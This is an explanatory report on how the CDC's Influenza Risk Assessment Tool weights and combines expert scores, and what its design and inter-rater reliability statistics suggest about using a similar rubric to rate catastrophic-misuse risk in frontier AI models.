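# Scoring catastrophic-misuse risk in frontier AI models with an expert rubric: what the CDC's Influenza Risk Assessment Tool shows about design and rater agreement

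## Expert scores for rare and severe risks

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT) to score influenza viruses that circulate in animals but not in people. Influenza specialists rate each virus on ten characteristics, such as whether it has already infected humans. The CDC combines their ratings into two scores from 1 to 10, one for how likely the virus is to start spreading between people and one for how much harm it would do if it did. The CDC has used the tool since 2011, so its scores are an unusually long public record of experts scoring a rare, severe and hard-to-predict danger.

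AI developers, governments and auditors must similarly judge whether a model could help someone cause death or damage on a very large scale, without a series of past disasters from which to estimate a rate. Their judgements are also hard to compare because each body uses its own tests and categories. A scoring sheet like the IRAT's is one possible remedy. Whether it would work depends on how closely experts agree when they use it and what their scores mean.

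### Choosing among viruses

Influenza A viruses live mainly in water birds and have adapted to poultry, pigs, horses, dogs and other animals. When two of them infect the same cell, they can exchange genes and produce a new virus, which sometimes spreads among people who have little immunity to it. *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness* (Harrington, Kackos and Webby, 2021) counts four influenza pandemics between 1918 and 2009. Before the last of these, specialists focused much of their attention on H5N1, a bird virus named for two proteins on its surface. The 2009 pandemic came instead from an H1N1 virus that formed in pigs from bird, human and pig strains. That pandemic was comparatively mild in most age groups, but it showed that health officials needed a standard way to compare strains and divide limited time and money among them.

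*Use of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool for Prepandemic Preparedness* (Burke and Trock, 2018) lists eleven types of new influenza virus that infected people within about a decade. A government cannot prepare equally for all of them. Harrington and colleagues note that changing an influenza vaccine typically takes at least six months from conception to distribution, so if officials wait for a pandemic to begin, they will have no matching vaccine for its first months. Officials therefore have to decide beforehand which viruses deserve a trial vaccine, a place in the national stockpile, closer surveillance or more laboratory research.

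Officials who ranked influenza viruses by the share of patients they kill would spend money on different viruses than officials who ranked them by pandemic history. H5N1 has caused hundreds of human infections and killed about 60 percent of those patients, but in more than twenty years it has rarely spread from person to person. H7N9, another bird virus, first appeared in people in 2013 and has caused 1,567 human cases, most after direct contact with birds, and 615 deaths. The only subtypes that have ever caused a pandemic are H1, H2 and H3.

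Officials also could not predict which virus would cause the next pandemic because, according to Burke and Trock, nobody fully understands how a pandemic virus emerges and surveillance may well miss the next one's immediate ancestor. The CDC therefore had a smaller aim when it began work on the IRAT in 2010. *Development of an Influenza Virologic Risk Assessment Tool* (Trock, Burke and Cox, 2012) described the objective as "a standardized set of considerations" for evaluating viruses before any pandemic. In October 2011 the CDC brought together influenza experts in human and animal health, laboratory workers, field epidemiologists and risk modellers for two days in Alexandria, Virginia. They agreed on ten characteristics for experts to score, which the tool calls risk elements, and defined low, moderate and high risk for each.

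A rubric is a fixed list of this kind, with written descriptions of what earns a low, middle or high score, and the specialists who apply it are an expert panel. Panel members all consider the same matters in the same terms, but they still use their own judgement, which is why a rubric is useful where data are scarce.

Scoring emergence and impact separately also helps with the H5N1 puzzle. The emergence score measures how likely a virus is to achieve sustained spread between people, and the impact score measures how much it would harm public health if it did. A virus can score high on one and low on the other, which a single number would not show. Among the fourteen viruses that CDC panels scored between 2011 and 2017, an H3N2 virus from pigs came close to the top-ranked H7N9 virus on emergence but scored far below it on impact.

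*Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* (Trock, Burke and Cox, 2015) explains that the CDC built the tool to focus limited resources on the viruses that current knowledge suggests are most dangerous, not to predict the next pandemic virus. The CDC also intends the scoring to expose gaps in the evidence that new studies could fill, document the reasons for a decision, and make it easy to reassess a virus when new data arrive. In 2016 the World Health Organization produced the closely related Tool for Influenza Pandemic Risk Assessment (TIPRA).

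In one vaccine decision, US officials used IRAT scores to narrow the options and other information to make the final choice. In 2014, experts applied a shortened version of the tool to ten groups of H5N1 virus to help choose which to add to the US vaccine stockpile. Judged against the vaccines already in the stockpile, the riskiest group scored 5.99, but the government chose the third-ranked group, which scored 5.61. Burke and Trock explain that production deadlines, existing contracts and the supply of suitable vaccine viruses also affected the choice.

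### Judging AI models

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest current level of ability. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause mass harm, especially with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. This definition excludes accidents and models that act against their operators' wishes, which call for different evidence.

Assessors of misuse risk usually want to know a model's uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could do with other available tools. A model that repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift to a specialist who owns the textbook, but it may give a good deal to someone who could not have found the right chapter, understood it or noticed their own mistakes. Because uplift depends on what the person could do without the model, an assessor cannot determine it from the model's answers alone.

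Developers make the first of these judgements, about their own products. Many publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers the company watches for and how it will respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of these and found large differences and large gaps. Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four areas of risk, and most do not explain why they chose those areas over others. Only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or the chain of causes that would lead to harm. None publishes scores for the severity or probability of the harms in its risk models. If two companies each say that a new model's risk is acceptable, an outsider cannot tell whether they have estimated the same level of risk or whether one tolerates more of it.

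Governments also make their own judgements, which can have large effects. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available. In August the White House reviewed a model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Because the framework is secret, nobody outside the process can apply it to the same model and check whether they reach the same answer.

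Independent evaluators, who assess models they did not develop, may be private auditors, research groups or government institutes, and their independence varies. A private auditor usually works for the company it examines. The US government's evaluation centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes concern about that independence after the centre's staff began reporting informally to a White House office.

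Evaluators also differ in what they can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system, works mainly through an API, and receives limited private information. At the next level, the work lasts months and includes a partial view of the system's inner workings, extensive internal documents, and interviews with staff. Two careful auditors at these levels could reach different conclusions about the same model because one had read test logs that the other never saw. A common rubric would not remove that difference, but it might show where they differed.

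### The American commitments of 2026

Comparing evaluators became a practical matter in late 2026. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. It should also have an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone else.

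The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters reported the outcome the next day in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

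All of this is voluntary. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments set a date for hiring the auditors but none for finishing the audits. None of the dated commitments gives the auditors a common scale, either. Under the accord, they judge whether a company's controls work, which is slightly different from judging how dangerous its model is. The two are hard to separate in practice, since a control that is adequate for a weak model may be inadequate for a strong one. If six companies hire separate auditors and each reports that the controls are sound, the reports will look alike whether or not the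 auditors applied the same standard.

*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies intend to set up a shared standards body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. Such a body could in principle require everyone to use the same rubric, but it would first need some reason to think that different evaluators would apply it in the same way.

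### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose someone who weighs 70 kilograms steps on two bathroom scales, twice each, and every reading is 75. The readings are reliable, meaning consistent, but they are not valid, meaning they do not measure what they are supposed to measure. More readings from the same two scales would never reveal the mistake, so the owner needs to check them with an object of known weight.

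A scale can also be unreliable but correct on average, as when it reads 66, 74, 69 and 71 for a person who weighs 70. Expert panels average their members' scores, so the mean may still be useful when members disagree widely. Members who agree may all be making the same mistake.

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which differences between scores reflect the things scored rather than the people scoring them. Statisticians have several measures for it. Validity is harder to test for pandemics and catastrophic misuse, because these events are so rare that there are few outcomes to check the scores against. The CDC claims only that the IRAT deals with "perceived pandemic potential" as experts estimate it. Trock and colleagues warn that the numbers may give an unfounded impression of precision.

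Evaluators usually test what an AI model can do, but people want to know how much risk it poses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that capability assessments do not measure that risk directly and may not reveal everything the model can do. Evaluators could agree exactly on a model's test results and still know little about the chance that anyone will use it to cause a catastrophe, because that chance also depends on who wants to do harm, what other resources they have and what obstacles they face.

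Trock and colleagues designed the IRAT on the assumption that experts with the same knowledge would give similar scores. But members of one panel also share the same instructions, the same organiser and often the same professional circle. In the CDC's procedure, they also see a summary of the first scores before they confirm their own. These shared conditions can bring their scores closer together without making the result repeatable elsewhere. A second panel, with another organiser and other documents, might agree just as closely on a different score. Independent teams evaluating AI models are like separate panels, so close agreement within one team is weak evidence that different teams' scores would be comparable.

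Three questions therefore need separate answers, for influenza viruses and for AI models alike:

- Do raters within a panel agree? This takes the individual scores of several people who rated the same virus or model, since an average conceals how far apart they were.
- Do separate panels agree? This takes two or more panels that score the same thing without consulting each other.
- Does the score track the risk? This takes some evidence from outside the panels, such as what the viruses or models later did.

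## How the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool produces a score

An IRAT score combines the judgements of two groups of experts. One group designed the tool and ranked its ten risk elements by importance. The other scores particular viruses on those elements but cannot change the elements or their ranking. The CDC then calculates the score, and anyone with the published averages can repeat the calculation.

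### The ten risk elements

Trock and colleagues set out what the designers required of an element. Experts had to be able to evaluate it, in words or in numbers. It also had to be independent of the other elements and could not repeat what another one measured. The designers settled on ten elements in three groups:

- Properties of the virus: genomic variation (how far its genes have changed or mixed with those of other viruses), receptor binding (whether it attaches better to human or to bird cells), transmission in laboratory animals, and antiviral treatment options.
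- Attributes of the human population: existing immunity, the severity of the disease, and antigenic relatedness (how closely the virus resembles those in current vaccines).
- Ecology and epidemiology: human infections, infections in animals, and global distribution in animals.

The "infections in animals" element covers which species the virus infects and whether it keeps spreading among them, and the "global distribution" element covers where it has spread and how fast. Both also include people's likely exposure to the animals, so they overlap a little even though the elements are required to be independent.

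Every element has written criteria for three ranges of scores. For the element "antiviral treatment options", an expert gives a virus 1 to 3 if there is no evidence of clinically relevant resistance to any approved drug. The score is 4 to 7 if the virus resists the M2 blockers, an older class of drugs, but remains sensitive to all the neuraminidase inhibitors, the class that includes oseltamivir (Tamiflu). The score is 8 to 10 if the virus resists even one neuraminidase inhibitor.

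Experts need fairly little judgment to apply these criteria, because laboratories can test for resistance. But an expert must still choose a number within the band, and two experts who agree on every fact could give 8 and 10. The criteria also go out of date as new drugs appear. The 2015 wording covers two classes of drugs, but the CDC now also lists baloxavir, which belongs to neither.

The CDC has also adjusted the risk bands. The original bands used whole numbers, so an average such as 7.5 fell between moderate and high, and the CDC called it moderate-high. The CDC now counts 1.0 to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 7.9 as moderate and 8.0 to 10.0 as high, so a 7.5 is moderate.

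### From a ranking to weights

Disease severity matters a great deal to how much harm a pandemic would do, but hardly at all to whether the virus will start spreading between people. The designers therefore asked 29 experts to judge the importance of the ten elements twice, once for emergence and once for impact.

For the risk of emergence, 27 of the 29 experts rated human infections "most important" and the other two rated them "very important". Transmission in laboratory animals came second, with 26 experts putting it in one of those two categories. Receptor binding and population immunity followed. Disease severity and antiviral treatment came last, and 24 experts rated this kind of information "not relevant".

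Disease severity moved to the top for impact, and 26 experts called it "most important". Population immunity came second, with 21 experts giving it that label, followed by human infections and antiviral treatment. The experts settled each order through discussion and two rounds of ranking, and the final order does not match the counts exactly. For example, infections in animals finished last, although only 11 experts called them irrelevant to impact, compared with 16 for global distribution.

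The designers did not ask anyone for numerical weights. People find it hard to give such numbers for many things at once, and specialists may favour their own fields. Trock and colleagues instead used a formula from decision analysis that needs only the ranking:

w_k = (1/K) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/K)

Here K is the number of elements, k is an element's place in the ranking and w_k is its weight. With ten elements, the first element's weight is one tenth of the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or 0.2929. The second element's sum starts at 1/2, so its weight is 0.1929. The next seven weights are 0.1429, 0.1096, 0.0846, 0.0646, 0.0479, 0.0336 and 0.0211. The last element's weight is one tenth of 1/10, or 0.0100.

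Decision analysts call these rank-order centroid weights because they lie at the centre of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. With two elements whose weights add up to 1, for example, the more important one must weigh between 0.5 and 1, and the formula gives it the midpoint, 0.75.

The method is easy to use and hard for any one specialist to skew, but it uses only the rank order of the elements. On the impact question, disease severity ranked above population immunity by only a few votes. Their weights, 0.2929 and 0.1929, would have been the same if the vote had been unanimous. The formula also gives every element some weight, even one that most experts consider irrelevant. The weights fall steeply with rank, so the top three elements carry 63 percent of the total and the bottom five carry less than 18 percent.

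Trock and colleagues print the last weight as 0.001, a tenth of what the formula gives, and use that figure in their example calculations. They state that the ten weights add up to 1, but the printed ones add up to 0.9911. The CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT)* (2024), a report on a single H5N1 virus, gives the last weight as 0.0100, which fits the formula. Its weights add up to 1.0001 because of rounding. For anyone reproducing the early scores, the error changes a virus's total by at most 0.09 points.

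### How experts score a virus

The CDC asks specialists to score one named strain, because related strains can differ in ways that matter. Each specialist scores only elements in their own field. The CDC at first limited each specialist to three elements, which kept expertise high, reduced the work and prevented one person's outlook from affecting most of the result. In the June 2024 assessment, each specialist scored between one and five elements.

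For each element, the expert gives a point score from 1 to 10 and written reasons for it, which may include unpublished observations. The expert also gives a confidence score for the quality of the available data, and a lower and an upper bound. The CDC defines the bounds as the lowest and highest scores the expert would accept from another expert scoring the same element. For example, an expert who gives a 6 with bounds of 4 and 7 would accept a colleague's score of 4 but not 3.

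For each element, the CDC averages the experts' lower bounds and, separately, their upper bounds, then applies the same weights it uses for the scores. The two results, called the mean-low and the mean-high, form a range around the virus's total. The range reflects how much disagreement the experts would tolerate. It is not a statistical confidence interval, and the experts' actual scores may fall outside it.

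Experts score each element in two rounds. After the first, the CDC checks how widely the scores for each element vary. A wide spread may mean that some experts have seen unpublished results, or that evidence is so scarce that everyone is partly guessing. The CDC shows the experts a summary of the first-round scores for their elements. Where the spread is wide, it also sends everyone who scored that element the written reasons for the scores, with names removed. Each expert can then confirm or change their original score.

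Finally, the CDC averages the point scores for each element, multiplies each average by the element's weight and adds up the ten results. It does this once with the emergence weights and once with the impact weights, which gives two totals. The calculation does not use the confidence scores. A virus that experts have hardly studied can therefore receive the same total as one they know well, and a reader would have to check the confidence scores to see the difference.

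As a low reference point, experts scored a 1996 duck virus from New York that had never infected people. It received 2.28 for emergence and 2.38 for impact.

### A worked example from 2024

In spring 2024, H5N1 was spreading among dairy cattle in the United States and had infected a person in Texas. The CDC chose that patient's virus, A/Texas/37/2024, for a new assessment. The experts came from the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration, the Departments of Defense, the Interior and Agriculture, and the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response. They submitted their scores by 26 June. The table gives the CDC's full calculation.

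| Risk element | Average score | Emergence weight | Emergence points | Impact weight | Impact points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human infections | 4.75 | 0.2929 | 1.39 | 0.1429 | 0.68 |
| Transmission in laboratory animals | 7.00 | 0.1929 | 1.35 | 0.0336 | 0.24 |
| Receptor binding | 3.00 | 0.1429 | 0.43 | 0.0646 | 0.19 |
| Population immunity | 9.14 | 0.1096 | 1.00 | 0.1929 | 1.76 |
| Infections in animals | 7.00 | 0.0846 | 0.59 | 0.0100 | 0.07 |
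| Genomic variation | 6.50 | 0.0646 | 0.42 | 0.0479 | 0.31 |
| Antigenic relatedness | 4.71 | 0.0479 | 0.23 | 0.0846 | 0.40 |
| Global distribution in animals | 6.17 | 0.0336 | 0.21 | 0.0211 | 0.13 |
| Disease severity | 6.71 | 0.0211 | 0.14 | 0.2929 | 1.97 |
| Antiviral treatment options | 3.40 | 0.0100 | 0.03 | 0.1096 | 0.37 |
| Total | | 1.0001 | 5.79 | 1.0001 | 6.12 |

Population immunity had the highest average score, 9.14, where a high score means people have little protection. Studies had found antibodies to H5N1 in fewer than 5 percent of people, even among poultry workers. Receptor binding scored only 3.00 because the virus still attached mainly to bird-type cells. Human infections scored 4.75. There had been 31 scattered H5N1 cases worldwide since January 2022, but no spread from person to person.

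Disease severity was harder to judge. The four US patients had been only mildly ill, but of the seven people worldwide who had developed symptoms from this branch of H5N1, four had become severely ill. Ferrets infected with the virus also died at high rates. Each expert had to decide how much weight to give these facts, and their scores averaged 6.71. Most of the evidence came from related viruses because the Texas strain was too new.

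Even clear criteria do not fully determine experts' scores. The CDC found no evidence of antiviral resistance in this virus, which would earn at most a 3 under the 2015 criteria. The average antiviral score was 3.40, so at least one expert must have scored it above 3.

The weights made little difference to this virus's totals. An unweighted average of the ten scores would be 5.84, close to both published totals. The weights mattered more for an H3N2 virus from pigs that experts scored in 2011. It scored 9.00 for transmission because it spread easily between laboratory animals, but only 3.67 for population immunity because many people already had some immunity. Its unweighted average would be 6.48, compared with 6.55 using the emergence weights and only 5.42 using the impact weights.

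Trock and colleagues suggest swapping two elements in the ranking and recalculating the score to see how much the order affects it. If laboratory transmission had ranked above human infections, the Texas virus would have scored 6.02 for emergence instead of 5.79, a modest change given that these two elements have the heaviest weights.

The CDC ran a different check on two elements, global distribution and laboratory transmission, for which experts' scores had ranged from moderate to high. It recalculated the totals with the lowest and then the highest of those scores, and reported that the virus stayed in the moderate category both times. The virus would have stayed in that category however much the experts disagreed about these two elements. If every expert had given both a 10, the emergence score would have been only 6.50, and if every expert had given both a 1, it would still have been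 4.46.

The moderate category is also wide. In the comparison that the CDC published with the Texas assessment, no virus reached the high category on either question. The highest emergence score was 7.5, for an H1N1 virus from Chinese pigs, and the highest impact score was also 7.5, for an H7N9 virus. Viruses with the same label can therefore have different scores. Among a selection of sixteen viruses, the Texas virus ranked sixth for emergence and seventh for impact.

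The virus scored 0.66 points higher for emergence and 0.12 points lower for impact than a related virus from Spanish mink did in 2023. The experts finished scoring before several more people in Colorado tested positive in July, so the CDC's report was slightly out of date when it appeared, even though the CDC produced it quickly.

### Scoring with a gap in the evidence

On 31 March 2013, Chinese officials notified the World Health Organization of three people infected with H7N9. The CDC assessed the virus in April, while laboratories were still testing whether it could spread between animals. The CDC therefore had no results yet to score for transmission in laboratory animals, the element with the second-largest weight for emergence.

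The CDC calculated H7N9's totals three times, replacing the missing score with the lowest possible score (1), the highest (10) and an informed guess (7). The guess was based on two observations: viruses with high scores on certain other elements had tended to spread well between laboratory animals, and H7N9 scored high on some of those elements. This reasoning was sensible, but it works only if the elements are related, which the designers had tried to avoid.

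| Score used for laboratory transmission | Emergence | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.24 | 7.14 |
| 7 | 6.40 | 7.35 |
| 10 | 6.98 | 7.45 |

The missing evidence could change the emergence score by about 1.7 points but the impact score by only 0.3, because the affected element has a weight of 0.1929 for emergence and 0.0336 for impact. Officials could be fairly sure that an H7N9 pandemic would be serious, but much less sure how likely one was. The CDC gave them the whole range for emergence and explained what evidence was missing.

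A stand-in score of 1 treats a missing study as if it had found the lowest possible risk. The April scores also included a 1 for global distribution, because investigators had so far found the virus in only a few live-bird markets in China. By May, experts had raised that score to 4.7.

By then, the first results from the animal experiments were also available, and experts gave laboratory transmission an average of 7.0, the same as the guess. The emergence total was 6.2 rather than 6.4, mainly because the experts had lowered their scores for infections in animals and antigenic relatedness. The CDC has also published May scores for two similar H7N9 viruses, of 6.4 for emergence and 7.2 for impact.

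The new evidence hardly changed the impact score, though Trock and colleagues give two different accounts of it. Their table shows a slight fall, from 7.1 in April to 7.0 in May, and the ten averages and weights it lists for April do produce 7.1. Their text instead gives an April score of almost 6.0, which would suggest that the new data made the virus look considerably more dangerous.

CDC experts rescored H7N9 every year from 2014 to 2017. The totals changed little, but the experts became more confident in them. New evidence lowered the scores for the H3N2 virus from pigs. Blood tests had shown that many adults aged 20 to 50 had antibodies against it, and most of the patients were children. Between the first assessment in December 2011 and the next, its emergence score fell from 6.5 to 6.1 and its impact score from 5.4 to 4.5, even though confirmed cases rose from 12 to 321.

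### Choosing a vaccine for the stockpile

The US government uses IRAT scores to help decide which vaccines to develop and buy. Slides from 2015 on the National Academies website list H7N9, H5N1, H9N2 and the H3N2 virus from pigs as examples. A pandemic plan from the US health department also describes using the results to decide whether to act on a virus at all, and repeating the scoring as new information arrives.

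The best-documented case is the 2014 comparison of ten groups of H5N1 virus, for which the CDC changed the tool. It dropped disease severity, population immunity, antiviral treatment, receptor binding and laboratory transmission, because on the available evidence all ten groups would have received almost the same scores for them. An element on which every candidate scores the same adds the same amount to each total, so it does not help distinguish the candidates, and it takes weight away from the elements that differ.

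The CDC also replaced the two usual questions, because the government already had some H5N1 vaccines in its stockpile and wanted to know which viruses remained most dangerous in spite of them. It wrote new questions about vaccines and ranked the five remaining elements by importance to those questions. With five elements, the formula gives weights of 0.4567 to human infections, 0.2567 to antigenic relatedness, 0.1567 to global distribution, 0.0900 to infections in animals and 0.0400 to genomic variation. Antigenic relatedness ranked second here, compared with seventh of ten in the standard emergence question.

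Experts scored antigenic relatedness twice, first against candidate vaccine viruses, which are strains that manufacturers could use to make new vaccines, and then against stockpiled vaccines. In an ordinary assessment, experts reconsider their scores individually before settling on final ones, but in this assessment they saw the averages and discussed them until they agreed.

When experts considered the stockpile, four of the ten groups scored above 5. The government eventually chose the group that ranked third, clade 2.3.2.1a. When the experts considered the candidate vaccine viruses, only the group that had ranked second for the stockpile scored above 5, and clade 2.3.2.1a ranked fourth.

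Practical constraints influenced the decision, but the chosen group also scored nearly as high as the top group, with a total 0.38 points lower. Both groups received 1.98 points for antigenic relatedness, and the chosen group received slightly more for human infections, the most important element (1.96 points against 1.83). It scored lower on the three elements with the smallest weights, especially global distribution.

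### The assessments of 2025

The CDC appears to have published its most recent scores on 2 May 2025 and released none in 2026. Its *Results of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* (2025) covers two more H5N1 viruses, which experts had scored by 14 March. A/California/147/2024 represents the viruses then circulating in dairy cows, and A/Washington/239/2024 represents those most common in wild birds.

| Virus | Emergence | Impact |
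|---|---|---|
| A/Texas/37/2024 | 5.79 | 6.12 |
| A/California/147/2024 | 5.59 | 5.91 |
| A/Washington/239/2024 | 5.21 | 6.00 |

Both new viruses scored slightly below the Texas one, although by then the United States had recorded 70 human cases in 2024 and 2025. The CDC reports that impact scores fell by "at least 0.09", but the published scores are at least 0.12 lower.

Experts again differed on several elements, including human infections, the element with the largest weight for emergence. The CDC recalculated the scores using the lowest and highest ratings for the disputed elements, and the viruses stayed in the moderate category. It also noted that the ranges from mean-low to mean-high overlapped with those of earlier H5N1 viruses, and concluded that the viruses "remain similar".

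By that standard, small differences between totals should not count for much. The California and Washington viruses differ by 0.38 points on emergence, the same as the gap between the highest-scoring group and the group chosen in the 2014 vaccine decision. The two gaps come from different sets of weights and are not strictly comparable, but the match suggests that the government gave up little by not choosing the highest-scoring group.

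CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *CDC review of two more US H5N1 viruses similar to earlier assessments* that the new assessments brought the number of viruses from this branch of H5N1 on the CDC's list to five. *CDC Adds 2 New H5N1 Viruses to Their IRAT List* (2025) puts the full list at 27 influenza viruses, up from four in 2012.

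## What inter-rater reliability is and how it is measured

The CDC's published averages do not show how far apart its experts were. Measuring their agreement requires their individual scores and a statistic that summarises how closely those scores match. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) cites a review that compared 43 measures of agreement between raters who sort things into categories. Cohen's kappa, the intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha are among the most common statistics, and they can give very different values for the same ratings.

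They share a basic idea. Scores differ partly because the things being scored differ and partly because the raters do. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, writes reliability as a share of the total variance, which is the usual measure of how spread out numbers are:

reliability = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance from rater error)

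A reliability of 0.80 means that 80 percent of the variance in scores comes from differences between the cases and 20 percent from differences between the raters. Nobody can observe a case's true score, so the formula treats whatever the raters' scores have in common as true. If every rater overestimates the same virus, their shared mistake makes the reliability look better.

### Agreement on categories

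Percentage agreement is the share of cases that two raters put in the same category. It is easy to calculate, but it also counts the cases where raters agree by luck. Hallgren imagines two raters who each label 10 percent of patients as depressed, at random. They would agree on 82 percent of the patients.

The same thing can happen with risk labels. In this invented example, two raters rate each of 20 AI models as low, moderate or high risk, and neither uses "low".

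| | Rater B: moderate | Rater B: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: moderate | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Rater A: high | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 2 | 20 |

The raters agree on 16 of the 20 models, or 80 percent. Each rates 90 percent of the models moderate and 10 percent high. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "moderate" for 81 percent of models (0.9 × 0.9) and "high" for 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). Chance alone would therefore produce 82 percent agreement on average, slightly more than the raters reach. They also never agree on which models are high-risk, which is probably what a reader would most want to know.

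Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the raters' observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they do no better than chance and negative when they do worse. In this example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or −0.11. In another made-up case, from Hallgren, two raters agree on 79 of 100 patients, close to the 80 percent above. Kappa is 0.58 there because the raters use their two categories about equally often, so the agreement expected by chance is only 50 percent.

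Hallgren warns that kappa can also mislead, because it can be too low when nearly all the cases fall into one category, as they do in the example of the 20 models. An older statistic called S avoids this by assuming that chance would spread the ratings evenly over the available categories. With three categories, S is 0.70 for the 20 models. If the rubric had offered only "moderate" and "high", S would have been 0.60 for the same ratings. Hayes and Krippendorff reject S partly because a rubric's designer can raise it by adding a category that nobody uses.

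They also object that kappa can rise when one rater is consistently stricter than the other, even though such a difference is a form of unreliability. If Rater A had called all four disputed models high and Rater B none, the raters would still agree on 80 percent of the models. But the agreement expected by chance would fall to 80 percent, and kappa would rise from −0.11 to 0.

Cohen's original formula also works only for two raters and treats every disagreement as equally serious, even though "low" against "high" on a risk scale is a worse disagreement than "moderate" against "high". Cohen later added a weighted version that accounts for this, and Joseph Fleiss devised a similar statistic for more than two raters.

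### Agreement on numbers

IRAT experts give scores from 1 to 10, so the size of a disagreement matters. The usual statistic for such scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the cases. It has several forms because analysts disagree about which differences between raters should count as error.

In a second invented example, two raters score three AI models for misuse risk.

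| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater C | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Rater D | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

The raters put the models in the same order with the same gaps between them, but Rater D always gives two points more. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) distinguishes two standards for judging such scores. Scores meet the consistency standard if one rater's equal the other's plus a constant, but absolute agreement requires them to be equal.

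The models' average scores are 4, 6 and 8, which have a variance of 4. The raters' averages are 5 and 7, which have a variance of 2. The raters differ by the same two points on every model, so there is no other variance. The ICC for consistency leaves out the raters' variance and comes to 4 / 4, or 1.0. The ICC for absolute agreement includes it and comes to 4 / (4 + 2), or 0.67.

Consistency is enough for someone who only wants to know which model is the most dangerous, provided that both raters score all three. A company that has promised stronger safeguards for any model scoring 6 or more needs absolute agreement, because Rater C's scores would trigger the safeguards for one model and Rater D's for two. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark recommend absolute agreement when people compare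 scores with a fixed criterion, such as an exam pass mark, and consistency for rankings.

Shrout and Fleiss (1979) show in *Intraclass Correlations* how much the choice of form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can matter. They calculated six versions of the ICC from one set of ratings, in which four judges had scored six targets.

| What the ICC assumes | One judge | Average of four judges |
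|---|---|---|
| Different judges score each target | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| The same judges score every target; absolute agreement | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| The same judges score every target; consistency | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The results vary so much mainly because some judges scored far more generously than others. By the paper's figures, differences in the judges' overall scoring levels produced about twice as much variance as differences between the targets. The forms of the ICC that measure consistency exclude this variance between judges. Reporting only "an ICC of 0.91" would not reveal it, which is why Koo and Li ask researchers to state exactly which form they used.

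Researchers must also decide whether their result applies only to the raters they tested or also to similar raters elsewhere. Shrout and Fleiss use consistency when the judges tested are the only ones of interest, and absolute agreement when the judges represent a larger population. In the second case, they write, the question is "whether the judges are interchangeable", which is also the question for independent evaluators of AI models. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should almost never treat raters as the only ones of interest, since even a stable team eventually changes members.

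### One rater or the average of several

When several people score the same case independently, some of their errors cancel out in the average. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps:

R = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater, m is the number of raters and R is the reliability of their average. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.40, the average of seven raters has a reliability of 2.8 / 3.4, or 0.82. Raising it to 0.90 would take 14 raters.

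In *Comparative Performance of AI Models and Clinicians in Evidence-Based Cardiovascular Disease Management*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) had six experts independently grade answers to medical questions. The reliability of their accuracy grades was 0.755 for one expert and 0.949 for the average of six, as the formula predicts.

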